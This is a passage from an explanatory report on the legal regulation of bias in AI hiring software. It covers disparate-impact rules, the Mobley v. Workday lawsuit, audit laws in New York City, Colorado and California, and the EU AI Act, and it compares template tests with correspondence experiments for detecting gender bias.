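The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official status. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies away from disparate-impact enforcement, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped investigating such cases, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the agency's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. The department argued that the guidelines had pressured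 employers into racial discrimination, because they could be liable for unequal outcomes even if they had not intended to discriminate.

The federal government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines themselves. According to the National Law Review, the official timetable calls for final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal was at the White House for review in October.

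None of this repeals disparate-impact liability. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel does not bind the courts. Applicants can still sue, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their selection procedures. Former EEOC leaders have disputed the opinion. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has applied the disparate-impact provisions for years without finding them unconstitutional, and that the Justice Department relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They seem to describe current law more accurately than the opinion does, though a future Supreme Court could change it.

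The retreat matters less for the bias that correspondence experiments measure. A lower score for Maria than for David on the same résumé is evidence of unequal treatment, and the federal government still enforces the law against that. Ogletree Deakins adds that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a separate theory of discrimination, so it would still be useful if the guidelines were abolished.

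### Mobley v. Workday

In the leading American case on hiring software, Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's products. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the allegation that Workday's AI recommendations discriminated by race, age and disability. Mobley and four other plaintiffs applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday, and employers rejected them almost every time without an interview.

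An early question in the Workday case was whether anyone could sue a software company that doesn't do the hiring itself. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing applicants (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). A vendor may therefore be liable alongside the employer. In June 2026, Sellers reported that a judge had refused to dismiss claims against the company (*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

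The age claim has advanced furthest. In May 2025 the court allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants over 40, and more than 15,000 have since joined. Workday has argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position that two federal appeals courts have taken, according to HR Dive. That argument would not defeat a gender claim, because Title VII's disparate-impact provisions cover applicants.

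The plaintiffs in the Workday case now want to represent nationwide classes alleging discrimination by sex, as well as by race, age and disability. These classes could include millions of people. Workday opposed this on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which cites the court filings. Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that each customer configures the software differently, and that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It also points out that applicants described the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not.

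These are one side's arguments, and the court will not hear them until March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software is biased. The dispute shows how hard it is for applicants to prove their case from rejections alone, because they don't know whether software scored them or what score the same application would have received under another name.

### Cities and states

The best-known law requiring bias audits is New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021. An employer that relies heavily on an automated hiring tool must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and still comply, although the published figure might help someone suing under Title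 VII.

When a tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. This can understate a disparity at a stricter cut-off. In the earlier invented example, women's scores average 2.7% below men's. With equal numbers of men and women, about 55% of men and 45% of women would score above the median, a ratio of 0.81. If the employer interviews only applicants above a score that 10% of men reach, the ratio falls to 0.60. The audit would therefore report a ratio just above four fifths, even though the ratio at the employer's cut-off is well below it.

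The city's guidance also appears to let auditors merge data from different positions and employers, a method that Fortune (2026) says hid the disparities at pymetrics. Enforcement is another weakness. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which employers used their discretion to decide that the law didn't apply to them. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

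Colorado has moved away from requiring employers to assess their systems. Its 2024 AI act, which never took effect, included broad duties to manage risks and assess impacts. The governor signed a replacement in May 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Lathrop GPM describes the new law as concentrating on disclosure and consumer rights. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists rankings, scores and recommendations among the outputs it covers, so a tool that shortlists applicants is covered if it materially influences the decision.

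An employer covered by the Colorado act must tell applicants that it uses such a tool. After a rejection, it must explain in plain language what part the tool played, and the applicant can ask how to correct factual errors in the data. But *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that applicants can't demand the correction of a score or prediction. If a model marked Maria down because of her name, the facts in her file could all be accurate, so this right would not help her. The state is still writing the detailed rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a business lobby asks for at least another twelve months. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

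California's privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day but apply to fewer systems. They cover a tool only if it replaces human decision-making, so a tool is not covered if a recruiter understands its output, considers other information and has the authority to change the decision. Covered businesses must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person. There is an exception for a tool that assesses only an applicant's ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on the exception would be wise to have test results showing that the tool meets these conditions.

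California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, bear more directly on gender bias. They apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems, and whether an employer tested for bias is relevant to a claim. Mills reports that since October 1, 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming AI.

### The European Union

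The EU's AI Act classes AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Providers will have to manage risks, examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the systems they use.

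These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for recruitment systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. In the meantime, older EU directives still prohibit direct and indirect sex discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact.

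The Act sets no four-fifths rule or other numerical limit on gender disparities. It regulates how companies build and supervise a system more than it regulates the resulting selection rates. This may catch problems before anyone applies, but a provider could document its training data carefully and still sell a model that scores women lower for carpentry jobs.

### What a template test could add

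None of these rules requires a company to compare a model's answers to occupation templates with labour statistics. Discrimination law uses labour statistics differently. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a case about race, the Supreme Court compared the teachers a school district had hired with the qualified teachers it could have hired from the local labour market. A template test uses imaginary workers and usually compares them with everyone in the country who holds the job.

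An employer could not defend a hiring model by showing that its outputs match national labour statistics, because a court would examine how the model treated the women who applied. A poor match would not prove a violation either, because the test includes no applicants or hiring decisions.

Audits of real outcomes have their own weakness in the most segregated occupations, where few applicants may be of one gender. Suppose 194 men and six women apply for a plumbing job, and the model passes 97 of the men and two of the women. The impact ratio is 0.67, but $z$ is only 0.80, so the difference could easily be chance. If one more woman had passed, the ratio would have been 1.00. An outcome audit is therefore least informative in the occupations where the PNAS experiment found that models put women at a disadvantage.

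Unlike a template test, a correspondence experiment can fill this gap. The auditor could run each of the 200 applications under a woman's name and a man's name, which gives 200 comparisons even though only six women applied. Swapping the names would also separate the effect of gender from differences in experience. If the six women were better qualified than most of the men, equal pass rates could hide a penalty against women that only the name swap would reveal.

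The template test is most useful before that experiment. It needs no applicants' data and costs very little, so an employer with hundreds of job titles could test them all and then run the more expensive experiments first on those with the strongest associations in the model. The employer should also include some jobs with weak associations, since a weak association does not guarantee equal treatment. The employer could repeat the template test whenever the vendor updates the model. A large change in the model female share would be a reason to repeat the hiring tests at once, but an unchanged share would not show that the model's decisions had stayed the same.
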